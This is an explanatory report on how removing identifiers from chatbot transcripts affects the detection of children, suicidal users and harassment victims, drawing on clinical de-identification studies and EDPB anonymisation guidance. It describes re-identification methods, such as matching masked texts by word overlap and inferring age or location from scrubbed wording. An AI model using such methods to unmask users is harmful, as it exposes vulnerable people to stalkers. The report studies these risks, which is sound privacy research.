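# Does removing identity from chat transcripts hide the users who need protection?

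## What is removed from a transcript, and which risks depend on the user

A chat transcript records what someone typed to a chatbot and what the chatbot answered. Companies study transcripts to improve their products and look for misuse, academics study them to learn what people use AI for, and lawyers now ask for them as evidence. Most of these readers don't need to know who the users are, so someone first removes the details that would identify them. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) announced the removal of such details from a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations that the newspaper was demanding in a copyright case. In January 2026, a US federal court upheld the order to hand over the cleaned sample, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

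Three terms for this work are easy to confuse. De-identification, the broadest, means removing or replacing details in a text that point to a particular person, however well that works. Pseudonymisation means replacing identifiers with stand-ins, such as "User 4471" for a name, so that whoever holds the key can still connect the records of one person. Anonymisation means changing data so that no one can identify a person from it by any means reasonably likely to be used. The difference matters legally in Europe because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2025), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, confirmed in separate guidelines that pseudonymised data remains personal if additional information could tie it to someone.

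Some dangers in a chat are the same whoever is typing, while others depend on the user. A reviewer can tell that a request for instructions to make a nerve agent is alarming without knowing who sent it. But a romantic role-play that is harmless for an adult is unsafe for a child of 12. A question about safe doses of a sedative can be routine from a nurse but a warning sign from a person in crisis (someone at risk of suicide or self-harm). One insulting text is unpleasant, but the thirtieth from the same former partner may be part of a stalking campaign. The person receiving it is a repeat target, meaning someone whom the same person or group goes after repeatedly.

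These categories overlap, as in this invented message:

> It's Leah. Callum got my new number (07700 900143) and it's started again. I'm 14, year 9 at Northmere High, and everyone there has seen what he posted. I can't sleep. I don't want to be here any more.

Suppose that Leah sent it at 2.40 a.m. on a Tuesday, from an account she had opened five weeks earlier with a false birth year of 1999, and that she had already written to the chatbot about Callum three times.

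### Five layers of identity

Leah's identity includes more than her name. It can be divided into five layers, which a company or research team can remove independently.

| Layer | What it covers | In Leah's case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers | Details in the text that name a person by themselves | Leah, Callum, the phone number |
| Indirect identifiers | Details that narrow down who someone is when combined | Age 14, year 9, Northmere High |
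| The link between conversations | Anything that connects several chats to one user | Three earlier chats about Callum |
| Timing and account data | When a message arrived, and what the service knows about the account | 2.40 a.m., five weeks old, stated birth year 1999 |
| Small groups | Any category in the results with few users in it | Pupils whose harasser has found their new number |

Real projects mix these freely. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied six months of conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot. Software removed details such as email addresses and financial information from the text, and the researchers published only figures that covered more than 200 users. But they kept an anonymous ID for each user, which let them follow individuals over time. Copilot users as a group moved towards more complex tasks over the period, mostly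 because newcomers had different habits. Individual users' habits barely changed, with shifts about a third the size of those in the group. Without the IDs, the researchers could easily have mistaken the trend for people learning. Similarly, without such IDs, a safety team that sees more distressed messages every month can't tell whether the same people are getting worse or new people are arriving.

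Cleaning the text also leaves a user's conversations linked to one another unless someone deliberately removes the link. *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, removed personal details from the text but included a scrambled ("hashed") internet address and a state-level location. The paper described tracing a conversation back to an individual as infeasible. That may be true, but in *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025), other researchers regrouped the conversations by user by combining the hashed addresses with the headers that browsers send. Hicke and Tomlinson tried something similar and advise caution, because several people can share one address.

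Timing and account data can pick people out without any text. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) selected its heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode by daily message counts alone.

### One message, five removals

After the removal of direct identifiers, Leah's message looks like this:

> It's [PERSON]. [PERSON] got my new number ([PHONE]) and it's started again. I'm 14, year 9 at Northmere High, and everyone there has seen what he posted. I can't sleep. I don't want to be here any more.

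The redacted message still shows nearly every warning sign, including a 14-year-old, a returning harasser, lost sleep and a last sentence that may be suicidal. The redaction does cause a smaller, less obvious loss. It replaces both names with the same word, so nobody can check whether the boy in this message is the boy in last month's. Pseudonymisation would avoid this by using labels such as "Person A" and "Person B" and keeping the same label for each person across transcripts.

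The placeholders imitate those of Privacy Filter, a free tool that OpenAI (2026) released in April 2026 for masking personal details in text. Its eight labels are people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. No label is specifically for ages, schools or illnesses, although the date label includes dates and years of birth. The year in "I was born in 2012" would therefore probably be masked, while "I'm 14" would probably stay.

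*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) suggests that direct identifiers make up little of what people disclose. Zaman and Garimella used a language model to search 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of them. Only 2% of those messages were mainly about personal identifiers, and another 2% about passwords and other credentials. Jobs and education made up 25%, mood and state of mind 12%, and age 1.5%. The age figure excludes ages mentioned in passing, because the model gave each message a single label, and the donors were all adults. Even so, a tool that removes only direct identifiers would leave most of this material untouched.

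Removing the indirect identifiers does more damage:

> It's [PERSON]. [PERSON] got my new number ([PHONE]) and it's started again. I'm [AGE], [YEAR] at [SCHOOL], and everyone there has seen what he posted. I can't sleep. I don't want to be here any more.

The message still shows the distress and the harassment, but no longer shows that the writer is a child. She could be a pupil or a 45-year-old teacher. A careful editor could instead write "13 to 17" for the age and "a secondary school" for the school's name, which keeps most of what a child protection worker needs and removes most of what a stranger could use. But anybody at Northmere High who saw Callum's posts would still recognise Leah from the rest of the sentence. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes the same problem with 202,590 donated conversations. The researchers' script removed names and contact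 details on each donor's own computer before upload, but people also describe life events, workplaces and other people, and the researchers know of no automatic method that removes those reliably. They decided against publishing the text, partly because several years of a person's life events, tied to age, gender and country, can identify someone even after the name is removed.

Without the link between conversations, Leah's fourth message about Callum looks like a single message about an unnamed person. Only the words "it's started again" suggest a history, and she might not have written them. The four chats also look as if they could come from four people.

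Removing timing and account data removes the time of day, the age of the account and any sign of whether Leah wrote ten minutes or two years ago. It also removes her false birth year, which does no harm because a system relying on it would have treated her as 27. The text was a better source on her age, as long as nobody had scrubbed it. The serious loss is the account itself, which the company would need to reach her after she closes the chat.

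Once an analyst applies a minimum group size, which drops any group of conversations with fewer than a set number of users, the output is only a list of topics and totals, with no messages to read. The privacy-preserving analysis systems that AI companies run produce this kind of output. If the minimum is 200 and 150 pupils have written about a harasser who found their new number, that topic disappears or merges into a broader one such as "problems at school", so Leah is at most counted in a total.

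### Three tests for anonymity

Companies have a legal reason to strip data this far, since the GDPR stops applying once the data is anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July 2026 and opened for comment until 30 October, explains how to tell whether data is anonymous. It defines identifying people broadly, as the ability to "distinguish them from others within a given context", which makes it possible to treat them differently even without knowing their names. This is in tension with protecting users, because showing one user a helpline banner or putting another in a stricter mode means treating them differently.

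The draft's three technical tests all date back to a 2014 opinion by regulators, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*.

A dataset passes the No Record Isolation test if it contains no unique combination of attribute values that relates to a single individual. A "record" means everything in the data known to concern the same person. Joining Leah's four chats under one stand-in therefore creates one longer record, and longer records are more likely to be unique. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the draft's example of failure, a table of five patients who each have a different combination of sex, birth date, postcode and diagnosis. This test was called "singling out" in the 2014 opinion, and that is what a protector must do to notice one account among thousands that mention bullying.

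In Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a dataset passes the No Linkage test if nobody can match one of its records to a record in a different dataset that certainly or very likely relates to the same person. The EDPB's example is a board-game shop that deletes its customers' names, although some of those customers list the games they own on a public website. If September's chats and October's are separate datasets, matching Leah across them is linkage, and if they are one dataset, joining her chats makes her record easier to isolate. Either way, data that shows Callum coming back is unlikely to pass, so a protector would probably lose that history.

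A dataset passes the No Inference test if nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from it. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights and interests, it relies on the data in question, and general knowledge or data about the wider population would not have been enough to reach it. For example, someone may guess from "green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but the dataset still passes because the guess does not rely on any data about Connor. For harder cases, the board suggests anonymising the original dataset and a copy without one person's data in the same way. If the conclusion follows from the first result but not the second, it came from that person's data.

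The test allows the conclusion that "14-year-olds who write about bullying at night are often distressed," because it would follow just as well without Leah's data. It rules out inferring an age or a condition for one account, as in "This user is about 14 and may be suicidal." Tools like OpenAI's age prediction, which estimates whether an account belongs to a minor, are built to make this kind of inference.

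The board accepts that data can fail a test and still be anonymous. PPC Land also describes its example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions, where almost every set of answers is unique but nothing ties any set to a person. Long chats are just as unique, but they usually reveal far more about the writer than opinions on films do. Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that the same dataset can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026) describes this ruling as the backdrop to the draft. A university without the key might hold anonymous chats while the company that supplied them holds personal data, with all the duties that come with it.

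The tests allow a company to protect users, because it may process personal data if it has a legal basis. But it can't call the data anonymous while it can still pick Leah out. The board treats data as obviously not anonymous when someone is clearly using it to evaluate, treat or influence a specific individual.

### Counting, finding and reaching

How much a removal hinders protection depends on what the protector is trying to do. Measuring how common a problem is, such as the share of teenage users who report harassment, requires age bands but not names. Counting people rather than chats also requires a link between each person's chats. To find one person, such as Leah, the protector must be able to tell her record apart from the others, probably using its history, but a label like "User 4471" can replace her name. Reaching her requires acting quickly, either while the conversation is still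 open or through a route back to her account, so a scrubbed copy that researchers open a year later doesn't help. One company can keep different copies for different aims. The OpenAI post about the 20 million scrubbed chats also describes a plan to detect safety problems in its products automatically, with threats to someone's life among the few things that may go to human reviewers.

All three aims usually rely on a detector, and two numbers describe how good it is. Recall is the share of true cases that it finds; medical papers call it sensitivity. Precision is the share of its alarms that are true cases. With TP for true cases found, FN for true cases missed and FP for false alarms:

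recall = TP / (TP + FN)  
precision = TP / (TP + FP)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 20 come from people in crisis. A detector raises 50 alarms, and 15 are correct. Its recall is 15/20, or 75%, and its precision is 15/50, or 30%. It misses five people in crisis, and 35 conversations get unnecessary attention.

This mediocre detector is good enough for counting people in crisis. Multiplying its 50 alarms by the precision and dividing by the recall gives 50 × 0.30 / 0.75 = 20, which is the correct number, provided that both rates still hold for the new data. The detector is less useful for finding those people, because it misses five of them. If the aim is to reach them, the harm from false alarms depends on the response. Showing 35 unnecessary helpline banners is a nuisance, while making 35 unnecessary calls to parents could do real harm. False alarms are a bigger problem when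 crises are rarer. If only 2 conversations in 1,000 came from people in crisis and the detector otherwise behaved the same way, about 36 of its 37 alarms would be false, and precision would fall to 4%.

Figures like these occur in practice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked a classifier that sorts ChatGPT conversations by whether the user is asking for something, getting a task done or expressing themselves. On 194 conversations that one of them had labelled by hand, it identified the expressive ones with a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.35, so it labelled about twice as many conversations expressive as it should have. Many of its mistakes were conversations where someone disclosed something personal while asking for practical help, which is a common way for users to reveal trouble.

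The same two measures, recall and precision, apply to the tools that remove personal details. On a standard benchmark, OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter finds 98% of personal details (recall) and that 94% of what it masks is personal (precision). On invented legal questions and medical consultations, before extra training, recall was 80% and precision only 41%. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which counts only the questioner's own details as personal and treats masking anyone else's name as an error. Training on a tenth of the available examples brought both figures to 96%. OpenAI still advises caution in medicine, law and education, where a missed name exposes someone and excess masking can remove context that a reviewer needs.

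## Removing names, dates and places: what studies of medical notes found

Hospitals faced this problem long before chatbot companies did. Doctors' free-text notes contain details missing from the rest of a patient's record, and researchers want to search millions of them, but the notes are full of names, dates and places. *Large-scale evaluation of automated clinical note de-identification* (Deleger, Molnar and colleagues, 2012) lists three ways to use such notes under the US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA): ask each patient for consent, obtain a waiver from an ethics board, or remove the identifying details. Asking millions of patients is rarely practical, so medical researchers built software that removes these details automatically. Several teams then measured whether other software could still find drugs, diseases or social problems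 in the remaining text.

US projects mostly follow HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule, which lists 18 kinds of detail to remove. *The Challenges of Creating a Gold Standard* reproduces the list, which includes names, places smaller than a state (except the first digits of the postcode), every part of a date except the year, phone numbers, email addresses and record numbers. Ages have to be removed only if they are above 89. A note about "a 14-year-old girl with low mood" can therefore keep her age, the fact that matters most for child protection, and a chatbot company that strips ages removes more than US hospitals have to.

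### How software cleans a note

The software first finds the identifying words and then conceals them. To find them, a model estimates how likely each word is to belong to a name, a place, a date or none of these. It uses the word itself, features such as capital letters, and the neighbouring words. In the invented sentence "Dr Okafor saw Ms Lind in Leeds on 3 March for low mood", for example, "Okafor" scores high as a name because it follows "Dr". The model is first trained on a large set of real notes in which people have marked every identifier.

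The best systems usually add fixed rules. Deleger's team wrote one that recognised email addresses and another that compared words with a list of names from the US census and the hospital's staff database. If the software recognised a name once, a third rule marked the same name everywhere else in that note.

Newer systems use language models, but these also need training. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* describes a first attempt to remove identifying details from Bordeaux University Hospital emergency notes using written instructions alone. This failed, and the researchers had to train the models on examples. Unfamiliar text is a problem for older systems too. *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* (Hartman, Howell and colleagues, 2020) reports that hospitals had made limited use of such software because nobody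 knew how well it would work on a new collection of notes.

An operator can make the software more cautious. Normally it keeps a word if "not identifying" is the most likely label. On a cautious setting, it keeps the word only if the model gives that label a probability of at least, say, 99%. Recall rises because the software misses fewer names, and precision falls because it removes more ordinary words.

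There are three main ways to conceal what the software has found. Tagging puts a label in place of the detail, as in the versions of Leah's message with [PERSON] and [PHONE]. Substitution puts in a realistic fake:

> It's Emma. Jake got my new number (07700 900682) and it's started again. I'm 17, year 12 at Elmfold High, and everyone there has seen what he posted. I can't sleep. I don't want to be here any more.

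Deletion takes out every sentence that contains an identifier:

> I can't sleep. I don't want to be here any more.

After deletion, Leah still sounds as if she may be suicidal, but the child and the harasser have both gone.

Replacing identifying details with realistic fakes protects privacy best when the software misses a real name, because nobody can tell it from the fakes around it. Researchers call this hiding in plain sight, and Carrell and colleagues (2013) found that it helped raise the effective recall of removal software from about 94% to 99%. But the fakes also hide the software's mistakes. Vakili and Dalianis, in *Utility Preservation of Clinical Text After De-Identification*, give the example of software that mistook the tibia, a leg bone, for a place. Readers who find a place tag where a bone should be can guess what happened, but a town's name would mislead them. Clinical staff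 in Stockholm who read cleaned records for the study strongly preferred tags because they could see what the software had done. A child protection worker would have the same reason to prefer them, because "[AGE]" shows that the age is missing, while an invented "17" could be mistaken for the real one.

Substitution can preserve a patient's timeline. If the software shifts all of the patient's dates by the same number of days, the gaps between events stay correct. Tags that all read "[DATE]" show neither the order of events nor the time between them.

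### Why most studies find little loss

Deleger and colleagues drew 3,503 notes from the five million that staff at Cincinnati Children's Hospital wrote in 2010. Two people marked every identifier, 30,815 in all. The best software found 92% of them with a precision of 95%, which was about as good as two other people managed on a tenth of the notes. The team then had a second program extract the names of medicines from 1,655 of the notes, once from the original text and once from each of six cleaned versions. They scored it with the F value, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

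F = 2PR / (P + R)

The program's F score was 92.64 out of 100 on the original notes and between 92.53 and 92.83 on the cleaned ones. Recall was 89.3% before cleaning and between 88.9% and 89.6% after. None of the differences in F score was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People had cleaned one of the six versions by hand, so even very accurate removal did not significantly lower the score.

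In this study, the team went beyond Safe Harbor by removing every age, not just those above 89. But a program doesn't need to know a child's age to recognise "ibuprofen" as a medicine, so the experiment could not have shown a loss in a task that depends on age.

Obeid and colleagues (2019) studied a task closer to detecting a crisis. Their models decided whether an emergency patient had an altered mental status, such as confusion or unusual drowsiness. The identity-removal software replaced 1,795 words or parts of identifiers across 1,113 notes, fewer than two per note. The best models classified 95% of the notes correctly both before and after the replacement, and no model's performance changed significantly. *Automated detection of altered mental status in emergency department clinical notes*, on the same task, reports that the researchers used diagnosis codes to get enough notes with the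 condition. False alarms would therefore be a bigger problem in chats, where crises are rarer.

Vakili and Dalianis trained language models on real and on pseudonymised Swedish records for three tasks: assigning diagnosis codes, judging how certain a stated diagnosis was, and finding medical terms. The models trained on pseudonymised records did not perform significantly worse on any of the three.

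This is probably because identifiers and medical evidence seldom share the same words. Meystre and colleagues (2014) found that removal tools wrongly marked only 0.81% of the medical terms in their notes as identifiers. *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?* (Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller, 2022) cites another measure from the same work, in which removing identifiers altered 1.2–3% of clinical concepts. A model that detects confusion relies on words such as "disoriented", which a tool that works properly would leave in place.

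Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2023) made a broader comparison in *Clinical Text Anonymization, its Influence on Downstream NLP Tasks*. They altered medical text in seven ways, trained versions of the language model BERT on the results, and tested them on unaltered text. The tests covered five kinds of task across six datasets, including sorting patients by smoking status and finding the illnesses that accompany obesity. Masking identifiers with "XXXX" did not lower the scores on average (the change was +0.4%). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the notes already contained fake names when the researchers received them, so the study compared masked names with fake names rather than real ones.

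The more drastic changes to the notes did lower scores. Masking every number lowered the score on one medication task by 5%, because doses are numbers. Merging two patients' notes into one document lowered scores by 7% on average, and merging four patients' notes lowered them by 21%. On the obesity task, merging four lowered the score by 37%.

The researchers also tested how much privacy each method provided. They assumed an attacker who has one original note about a known patient and searches a cleaned database for that patient by looking for the text with the most words in common. Among 3,500 notes, this search matched every masked note to its original. It also succeeded every time after the researchers shuffled sentences or replaced words with synonyms. Only merging notes reduced its success rate, to 28% for groups of four.

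So the method that didn't harm detection also didn't protect against this attack. The same would probably be true of chats. If a company masked names but kept each user's conversations together, a parent or ex-partner with a screenshot of one chat could use it to find all of that user's other chats.

### When detection suffers

A remover that makes too many mistakes also does damage. To measure how much, Berg and colleagues (2020) deliberately created bad removers by setting one for Swedish hospital notes to five levels of caution. They combined each level with four ways of concealing words: substitutes, tags, "XXXX", and deletion of the whole sentence. They then trained programs on each version of the data to find diseases, drugs, symptoms and body parts.

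At the ordinary setting, the remover had a recall of 93% and a precision of 96%, and it affected about 1% of the medical terms. At the most cautious setting, recall rose to 99.9% but precision fell to 13%. The remover concealed about seven harmless words for every identifying one and wrongly flagged about a third of all medical terms as identifiers, which clearly harmed the programs' performance. At a middle setting, the loss was surprisingly small if the researchers used tags, "XXXX" or substitutes, even though precision was 45% and more than half of the concealed words were harmless.

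Deleting whole sentences did far more damage, and the damage grew the more readily the remover flagged text as identifying. One reason is that people put related facts in the same sentence. Of the sentences that gave a patient's age, 67% also mentioned a disease, as in "82 year old man with Alzheimers". Leah also mentions her age, her school and the harassment in one sentence.

The evidence on deletion is mixed. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues describe a later study by Vakili and colleagues (2022) in which models did no worse even after the researchers removed the sentences containing identifiers. The amount of text may explain part of the disagreement. Berg's team deleted sentences from three small collections, each with fewer than 8,000 labelled terms, so every deletion removed scarce examples.

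*Impact Analysis of De-Identification in Clinical Notes Classification* (Baumgartner, Schreier and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest losses. It studied an Austrian programme that monitors heart failure patients at home, where staff write notes with a median length of 23 words. The researchers ran two tools for removing identifying details on 28,892 of these notes. The narrow tool used the names of people registered in the programme, plus rules for phone numbers and titles such as "Dr." The broad tool used names from Wikipedia and searched for runs of capitalised nouns, which is risky in German because every noun is capitalised.

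In a hand-checked sample of about 200 notes, the narrow remover kept 62% of the material it should have kept, and the broad one only 23%. Two programs then sorted the notes by subject, one using keyword rules and the other a model that compares the meaning of texts.

| Remover | Sorting program | Notes sorted differently after cleaning | Recall, medical notes | Recall, technical notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
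| Narrow | Keyword rules | 2% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Narrow | Meaning model | 57% | 76% | 29% |
| Broad | Keyword rules | 90% | 23% | 8% |
| Broad | Meaning model | 95% | 29% | 1.5% |

Nobody had labelled these notes by hand, so recall here means agreement with the same program's output on the original text. If the program was wrong about the original text, a changed answer could be an improvement. The figures for the meaning model are also hard to interpret, because it learns from the notes it sorts, and Baumgartner and colleagues don't report how much its answers would vary between two runs on the same text. The figures for the keyword rules are more convincing, because the rules stayed the same when the researchers switched removers, yet recall on medical notes fell from 99% to 23%.

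Even a tool that removes identifying details well will hide some relevant cases when those details are the evidence. Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, looked for unstable housing in the records of pregnant patients at a US hospital group. They gave a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same 539 notes before and after identifying details were removed. It found 90.6% of the notes that described current housing problems in the originals but 81.2% in the cleaned versions, so the share it missed doubled. Precision rose slightly, from 83% to 86%.

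The researchers found that recall dropped partly because the remover had replaced towns and counties with the names of medical facilities and, in one case, a jail. As a result, GPT-4 sometimes concluded that a patient with a home had none, or overlooked the mention of housing. Shifted dates also made past problems look current. Places and other details seem to have mattered more than dates, because recall was still only 83.4% in a version with the dates intact. GPT-4's answers vary a little from run to run, which may account for some of the drop. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but it couldn't tell from a false address where a patient lives.

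A detector can also perform worse because its training text differs from the text it classifies. In *Evaluating the Impact of Text De-Identification on Downstream NLP Tasks*, Lothritz, Lebichot and colleagues (2023) removed only people's names from nine collections of ordinary text, including news, fraudulent emails and French emails from a bank's customers. When they cleaned the training and test texts in the same way, the losses were mostly small. The bank emails are probably the closest to chats. One model sorted them into 19 topics with an F value of 0.626 on the originals and between 0.595 and 0.683 on the six cleaned versions.

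Results varied more when a model trained on original text was tested on cleaned text. Fraud detection didn't suffer, but the score of a BERT model that detected bias in news articles fell from 0.653 to 0.546 when numbered tags replaced the names. A model trained on tagged text scored 0.654. In a test of whether sentences were grammatical, deleting the names lowered the score from 0.555 to 0.335, as expected, since many sentences had lost their subject.

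A company could easily create this mismatch by developing a crisis detector on unscrubbed chats and then giving it to outside researchers who have only scrubbed ones. Lothritz and colleagues recommend scrubbing text before training and using the same method throughout.

Lampoltshammer and colleagues (2019) tested sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, on Twitter posts. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that anonymisation can make sentiment analysis significantly worse. Twitter posts resemble chat messages more than hospital notes do, and detecting a crisis is more like judging a user's mood than finding the name of a medicine. Short posts also leave a program few other words to use when some are removed.

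### Whose details the software gets wrong

Software that removes identifying details misses some kinds much more often than others, which its overall score doesn't show. In one sample, Deleger's software missed 38 of 952 names (4%) but 27 of 209 ages (13%). It missed first names more often when they appeared without a surname, which matters for chats because people in them are usually mentioned by first name alone. It also mistook some pain scores, such as "2/10", for dates.

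Diseases named after people cause the opposite error. Berg's team found that every version of their remover misclassified Sjögren syndrome and von Willebrand disease as surnames. Terms that resembled common Swedish surnames were most at risk. A search for one of these diseases could therefore miss patients who have it, a problem that would not affect a search for diabetes.

Errors could also affect some groups of people more than others. A list based on the US census and a hospital's staff probably covers common American names better than those of recent immigrants, so a remover that relies on it may expose the immigrants more often. When a name is also an ordinary word, such as Hope or Will, the software may miss the name and expose the person, or mask the ordinary word and remove evidence a detector could use. Lothritz and colleagues warn that if the fake names used as substitutes come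 from too short a list, a model trained on the text may learn to treat particular names unfairly.

None of these studies broke down its removal tool's errors by ethnicity or first language. Ralevski and colleagues did compare errors between groups for the detector, GPT-4. Its rates of false alarms and missed cases differed between age, racial and ethnic groups, but the margins of error overlapped except where a group had fewer than five members. With samples that small, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

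### Do the findings carry over to chats?

These findings apply best to what users say about their own state. Masking Leah's name leaves "I don't want to be here any more" intact, just as masking a patient's name leaves "disoriented" in a medical note. Removers can also handle psychiatric notes. In a test on 500 mental health notes, *Development and evaluation of a de-identification procedure for a case register* reports a recall of 97.6% and a precision of 98.8%, with only 30 items masked by mistake. Judging by Berg's experiment, so few mistakes should barely affect a detector. But that test assessed only the remover, and none of the studies above compared how well software finds suicidal statements before and after identifying details were removed.

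The losses could also be larger in chats than in notes. Clinicians describe patients in fairly standard terms, and a psychiatrist who suspects a suicide risk will usually write the word "suicidal". Users often only hint at suicidal thoughts, and each missing word matters more when the evidence consists of hints.

The removed words can also matter more in a chat than in a medical note. Dates made up over a third of the identifiers in the notes Deleger studied, and many dates in medical notes only record when something happened. In a message such as "I've decided on the 14th", the date may be part of a suicide plan. If a tag replaced it, a reader could tell that the user had picked a day, but not whether it was tomorrow or next month. "I'm on the bridge at Northmere" would become "I'm on the bridge at [PLACE]", which still sounds alarming, but a reader wouldn't know where to send help.

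Removal software is also likely to make more mistakes on informal text. When Deleger's team retrained their software on a set of nursing notes with few identifiers, its recall fell to 58%. Before extra training, OpenAI's Privacy Filter had 41% precision on invented legal and medical questions. That is close to the 45% that did little harm in Berg's experiment, so a detector might still work on text tagged this imprecisely. If the company deleted whole sentences instead, the same mistakes could remove much of the conversation.

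These findings are hard to apply to chat transcripts, mainly because the medical researchers kept so much information. Safe Harbor allows a child's age to stay in the note. Researchers who did remove ages, including Deleger's and Berg's teams, tested tasks such as finding drug names, for which age hardly matters. They did not test whether software could still tell a dangerous conversation with a child from a harmless one with an adult.

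Medical researchers also usually keep a code that connects each patient's records. Ralevski and colleagues could pick out a patient's most recent relevant note from before her pregnancy only because the notes were still linked to her. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues likewise imagine a database for their privacy test that keeps everything about a patient under one ID, because some models need to learn from a patient's history. These studies therefore can't show what happens when a company cuts the link between Leah's four chats and loses the history of harassment.

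An experiment on chats could fill these gaps. Researchers would need conversations in which trained reviewers had already marked the warning signs, along with reliable information about each user's age. They could make three versions of each chat by replacing identifying details with tags, replacing them with substitutes, or deleting them. They could then run the same detector on every version, with and without the links between a user's chats. Separate scores for children, people in crisis and repeat targets would show which users each method puts at risk.

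## What scrubbed text still reveals about its writer

Removal software looks for particular kinds of words, such as names and places, but readers can learn about a writer from almost any words. Suppose that Leah had written this instead:

> Mum takes my phone off me at ten so I have to be quick. Got double maths first thing and he'll be on the bus again.

The message contains no name, age or school, so most removal tools would leave it almost unchanged. Most readers would still guess that a schoolchild wrote it, because few adults have to hand their phone to their mother at night or start the day with double maths. A language model can make the same guess, because its training text shows which phrases tend to come from which kinds of people. Anyone can get this guess by pasting the message into the model and asking the writer's age.

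Wording can reveal where someone lives. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give the example of a commuter who always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. Routines can reveal an illness. Someone who spends four hours "on the machine" every Monday, Wednesday and Friday is probably having dialysis. The instructions to the model in *GraphProfiler* (2026) list school and career timelines, the ages of the writer's children, and retirement as clues to the writer's age.

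Memories also reveal a writer's age, though less precisely than a model's answer may suggest. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) discusses a post that mentions an "Industrial Area roundabout", the evening prayer, and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The paper places the writer in Doha and estimates their age at 28 to 33. But someone who was at school in 2010 could be about 21 to 34 in 2026. An error of a few years matters a lot when deciding whether someone is 17 or 20, even though it hardly matters to an advertiser.

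### Guessing traits from Reddit comments

In 2023, Staab's team ran the first large test of how well language models infer personal traits from text. They took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours working out eight traits by hand: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They kept the 1,066 labels they were reasonably certain of and had nine language models infer the same traits. GPT-4 did best, matching the label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. It got sex right in 97.8% of cases, location in 86.2%, age in 78.3% and income in 62.5%.

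The researchers could label a trait only if they found a clue to it, and many chats contain none, so these figures don't give the chance of guessing a random user's age. They also didn't check their labels with the Reddit users, so a "correct" guess is one that agrees with the researchers. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and larger models did better in the study, so current models would probably beat it.

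The team then masked the comments with a commercial tool from Microsoft, which removed places, people, organisations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4 still identified the writer's location correctly about 55% of the time. Masking worked best on the traits that people had found easiest to label, usually because the writer had stated them. GPT-4's accuracy on those traits fell from 85% to 44%. On the hardest traits it fell only from 69% to 62%, although that group had fewer than 25 labels.

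None of the eight traits was a health condition, so the study provides little evidence of how often a model could infer depression or an eating disorder from a scrubbed chat.

A company that deletes chat transcripts can still hold information about its users' ages if it keeps the model's recurrent states. A recurrent state is a running numerical summary, kept by some language models, of everything they have processed in a conversation. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimated the ages of 300 invented authors from less than 0.2% of the numbers in these states, without using any of the text. The estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. That is too inaccurate to tell a 14-year-old from a 19-year-old.

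### How well writing shows that someone is a child

Researchers estimated age from writing long before chatbots. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes a system that sorted blogs by the writer's age into three groups, 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47, with 76.1% accuracy. Always choosing the largest group would have been right 42.7% of the time. But the groups leave out everyone from 18 to 22, the adults who are probably hardest to tell from teenagers.

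Short messages also make it harder to learn about a writer. Most studies of Twitter posts combined many posts by the same user, and one system in the survey reached 88% accuracy with more than 600 posts per person. A single chat has far less text, and if a company has cut the link between a user's chats, nobody can combine them.

Good overall scores can hide failures with teenagers. In *TextAge* (2024), a language model trained to separate under-age writers from adults had a recall of 96% and a precision of 97%. When the same type of model had to choose between narrower age bands, it identified 98% of the young children but only 11% of the teenagers. It may have put many teenagers in the children's band, which would matter little if it only had to decide whether they were under 18. But if the dataset contained few teenagers, the good score for separating minors from adults would mostly reflect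 how easy young children are to recognise.

The study closest to chatbot conversations is *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They generated 8,328 conversations in Chinese, about half from anonymised requests for psychological help and the rest from topics in school textbooks, adult courses and exams. None of the 1,665 test conversations stated the user's age or stage of life, and half were with under-18s. The adults were deliberately difficult cases, such as university students with worries much like a teenager's.

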